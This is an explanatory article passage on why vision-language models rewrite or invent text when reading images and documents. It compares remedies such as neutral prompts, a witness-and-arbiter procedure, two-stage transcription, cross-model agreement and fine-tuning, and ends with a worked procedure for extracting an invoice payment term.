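An instruction to read literally is meant to counter a model's preference for real words and correct grammar. It doesn't supply missing visual detail, and a strict schema can override it, as PhantomFill found with instructions not to infer an answer.

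### Telling a model to trust the image

When text in the prompt causes the bias, a user can tell the model to rely on the page instead. Deng and colleagues added the sentence "Please focus on the image to answer the question" to the prompt. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the text preference ratio was 14.2% with this sentence and 16.8% with one telling the model to focus on the text. The two opposite instructions differed by only 2.6 points, and the difference from a neutral prompt is probably smaller.

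Those figures come from photographs, where the instruction raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with false descriptions from 50.79% to 54.78%. It did not improve accuracy on documents. Averaged over true, false and irrelevant text, Qwen2-VL-7B's DocVQA accuracy was 80.83% without the instruction and 80.77% with it, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B's fell from 51.07% to 49.27%.

Stronger wording had a larger effect on a newer model. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% on the strange scenes that Lai and Huang paired with false sentences. An explicit warning that the text might be fabricated raised the score to 48.5%. An instruction to ignore text that conflicted with the image raised it to 57.3%, which still left more than four answers in ten wrong. That instruction would also lose the benefit of good draft OCR, which is most useful where the model's own reading is wrong.

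Leaving an unnecessary hint out of the prompt avoids the problem. If the prompt needs the text, it may be better to put it after the image. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 followed text more when it came before the image, whether the text was true, false or irrelevant, but they tested the order on only this model.

### Reading the image before the text

Lai and Huang also tested procedures that change when a model sees the text or how the model uses it. The table gives GPT-5.1's accuracy on the 499 strange scenes with false sentences.

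| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer from image and text together | 7.9% |
| Describe the image in one call, answer in a second | 11.8% |
| Describe the image, then answer, in one call | 24.5% |
| Draft an answer, then check and revise it | 43.9% |
| Compare image and text step by step | 48.1% |
| List visual and textual evidence separately, then answer | 73.5% |
| Witness and arbiter, with the text shown to both | 63.7% |
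| Witness and arbiter, with the text withheld from the witness | 84.2% |

In the last two procedures, the first call, the "witness", receives the image and the question, describes what the image shows and gives a confidence score. The second call, the "arbiter", receives the question, the description and the supplied text, but not the image. Its instructions are to prefer the description to the text if the two conflict and the witness's confidence is above 0.7. It may rely on the text if confidence is below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see the relevant evidence.

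Describing the image first barely helped on its own. The witness and arbiter did far better, even when the witness could read the false sentence. A likely explanation is that the arbiter had rules for settling a conflict, but the prompts also differ in other ways. Checking a draft was less effective than listing the evidence separately, possibly because the false sentence had already shaped the draft.

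The last two rows give the best evidence for withholding text, since they differ only in whether the witness has access to the false sentence. Withholding the sentence added 20.5 points for GPT-5.1. Four of the other models gained between 3.5 and 8.2 points, and Kimi-K2.5 lost 5.2.

Step-by-step comparison, a more meaningful test of reasoning than the one in FaithC4, had mixed results. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 66.7% to 46.2% and Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct from 77.8% to 55.5%. A longer argument gives a model more chances to notice what the image shows, but also to dismiss it.

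The witness and arbiter took about 1.5 times as long as a single call, and details sometimes got lost between the two. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct correctly identified a rabbit-shaped tag when it answered directly, but called it "rectangular or square" under this procedure. The model's overall score fell from 77.8% to 68.0%. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences instead of Gemini, three of the four models tested did better with the ordinary prompt.

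These scores also don't predict how well the procedure would work on an invoice. GPT-5.1's witness descriptions scored only 49.7% when treated as answers, so the arbiter added 34.5 points. Some of that gain may have come from turning a loose description into a direct answer. When a model copies a line of print, its first output is already the answer, so there is no description to convert. The first step, in which the model reads the page without the hint, is the most likely to carry over.

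### Transcribing before extracting

A program can also have one model transcribe the whole page and another extract the requested fields from the transcript, so the field names can't influence the first reading.

Lee and colleagues compared seven two-stage systems with five VLMs that worked directly from the page images. The task was to find Amazon's ten-character product identifiers in 150 real documents about product compliance. These identifiers look random, so a language prior is of little help in predicting them. The two-stage systems had a median F1 score of 93.5%, and the direct VLMs had a median of 68.6%.

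However, every two-stage system used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for extraction, while the direct models were all small. Lee and colleagues did not give Claude the page images, so the gap may come from the stronger extractor. The best direct model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.8%, slightly above the two-stage median.

Using two stages also doesn't stop the second model from inventing a value. It still receives the schema, and the models in PhantomFill invented answers when their only input was text. A program can at least search the transcript to check whether a returned value was on the page.

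### Agreement between models

Models can agree on a wrong reading, so accepting a string because several models return it does not guarantee a literal reading. Cheng and colleagues tested this procedure on SceneFaith with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The three agreed exactly on 474 of the 781 images, and 18 of those answers were wrong, 16 of them because the models gave the dictionary spelling.

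Checking for agreement was still useful. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of the three models, misread about 91 of the 781 words. Comparing its readings with the other two models' would have flagged 73 of those errors, assuming the agreement test used the same outputs. But a reviewer would have had to look at 307 images to find them, because the models also disagreed about many words that Gemini had read correctly. Ordinary documents contain fewer misspellings, so they should produce fewer disagreements.

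The remaining errors are those all three models share. If the models had rewritten words independently, all three would have rewritten the same word about three times in 781, given their separate rates. They did so at least 16 times. Some overlap is to be expected, because a tiny change in a long word is hard for any model to detect and the scene favors the same correction for each.

Adding Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, a weaker model with the same bias, as a fourth model removed 165 correct answers from the accepted set and none of the 18 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong therefore rose from 3.8% to 5.8%, and the reviewer had more work.

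DAISY's results show the same problem in a real document. Gemini with its first prompt, Marker, Mistral OCR and Equalify Reflow (a conversion tool that uses Claude) all changed "theme" to "them". A vote among those four would have accepted the correction, but a comparison with ABBYY FineReader would have flagged it. A traditional OCR engine is therefore probably a better check than another VLM.

Running one model twice is cheaper but catches only errors that differ between runs. The few corrections that Gemini still made with the stricter prompt changed from run to run, so comparing two runs would expose many of them. The comparison would miss Marker's seven changes because they would be the same each time.

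### Training on conflicting examples

An organisation that can train its own model can try to reduce the bias that way. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B Instruct on clear and blurred versions of 300 scenes. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from correct answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded exact matches and gave partial credit for near misses. The results for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

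| Measure | Before training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches, all images | 67.93% | 81.90% | 82.44% |
| Exact matches, clear images | 66.07% | 83.35% | 84.08% |
| Exact matches, blurred images | 69.78% | 80.45% | 80.79% |
| Both versions of a scene correct | 42.25% | 66.58% | 67.65% |

Nearly all of the gain came from fine-tuning. Oddly, before training (first column), the model did better on blurred images than on clear ones, whereas all 15 models in the main benchmark copied fewer blurred words. At that stage, it also got both versions right less often than the roughly 46% expected if success on one were independent of success on the other.

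The correct answer for a blurred image may have been the dictionary spelling. Cheng and colleagues argue that models should preserve clear text and use context when the characters are uncertain, but in describing the pilot they don't say which answer counted as correct for blurred images. If it was the dictionary spelling, the overall score mixes copying with correction, and the rise on clear images, from 66.07% to 83.35%, is the better measure of literal reading.

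Cheng and colleagues note that further evaluation needs independent test data, matched computing budgets and more models. The test images are also full of the kinds of misspelling that SceneFaith was built around, so a model could do well on the clear images by learning to favour odd spellings in general. Adding ordinary, correctly spelled signs to the test would show whether the model had started to introduce errors.

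Deng and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to resist being misled by false text in the prompt. Accuracy on photographs with a false description rose from 50.79% to 82.72% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 28.69% to 71.25% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

The models also made less use of true descriptions, and Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy when given them fell from 92.76% to 87.01%. In a separate comparison, training without text-only examples could make a model reject supplied text indiscriminately. A company that relies on draft OCR would need to check for this.

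Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on DocVQA from 51.07% to 56.17%, averaged over true, false and irrelevant text, a smaller gain than Qwen2-VL-7B's 8 points. It helped more than instructing the models to focus on the image, which had helped neither on documents. Like fine-tuning, disabling attention heads changes the model itself, but researchers have tested it only on counting and colour.

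### A procedure for one invoice field

Suppose a company wants the payment term from the invoice marked "Net 80 days", and its records show that the supplier normally allows 30. The following procedure combines the remedies above, though nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

**1. Make a neutral request.** The model receives the page image and a request that leaves out the supplier's usual term, any list of common terms and any sample value:

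> Does this page state a payment term? If it does, copy the full line exactly as printed, including any errors. If it does not, return "not on document". If you cannot read it, return "unreadable".

**2. Read a crop separately.** A program crops the whole line at full resolution and passes it to a traditional OCR engine, without the first reading or the rest of the page. If the first answer was "not on document", there is no line to crop, so the program runs the engine on the whole page and searches for words such as "payment", "net" and "due".

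**3. Comparing the readings in code.** The program ignores only differences in spacing. It shouldn't use another language model to pick the better reading, because that model would have its own biases about payment terms. Looser matching can also let wrong answers through. When Cheng and colleagues relaxed their rule for agreement between three models, it accepted 19 more answers, and 10 of those were wrong.

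**4. Disagreements should go to a person.** So should any answer of "unreadable", and any answer of "not on document" where the search found a likely line. The reviewer sees the crop and the full page, and types the term before seeing either machine reading. Expectations also influence how people read, so showing the reviewer "Net 30 days" first could bias the check.

The program looks up the supplier's usual term only after these steps. An unusual term may justify asking the supplier about it, but it doesn't justify changing the transcript.

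| Step | Source of bias it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out hints | Facts in the prompt | Withholding false text from the witness raised scores for five of six models, on strange scenes |
| "Exactly as printed" | Preference for real words and correct grammar | Small gains for two models in FaithC4, and fewer changes in DAISY's test of one report |
| "Not on document" and "unreadable" | Pressure to fill a field | GPT-5.5 used escape values reliably in text-only tests, but most open models did not |
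| Cropped second reading | Surroundings and genre | Cropping reduced rewriting for four VLMs in SceneFaith, and traditional engines rarely rewrote words in FaithC4 |
| Comparison | Errors the two readers don't share | SceneFaith's agreement test, which used three or four VLMs on the same image |
| Human review | Errors that the comparison flags | None of these studies measured how accurate reviewers are |

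The second reading can also fail. If the crop contains the wrong line, even a perfect transcript of it is useless. A traditional engine may misread a smudged 8 as a 3, in which case both readings could be 30 for different reasons.

Suppose, using invented error rates, that the first reading replaces an unusual term with the usual one on 2% of invoices with unusual terms, and the second does so on 1%. If the errors were independent, both readings would make the error on about 2 of 10,000 such invoices. If every error in the second reading also occurred in the first, both would make it on 100, and the comparison would flag none of them.

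To find them, the company has to check some of the accepted invoices against the scans. Most of these should be invoices where both readings gave the supplier's usual term, because a "Net 80 days" rewritten as the usual term would be among them.
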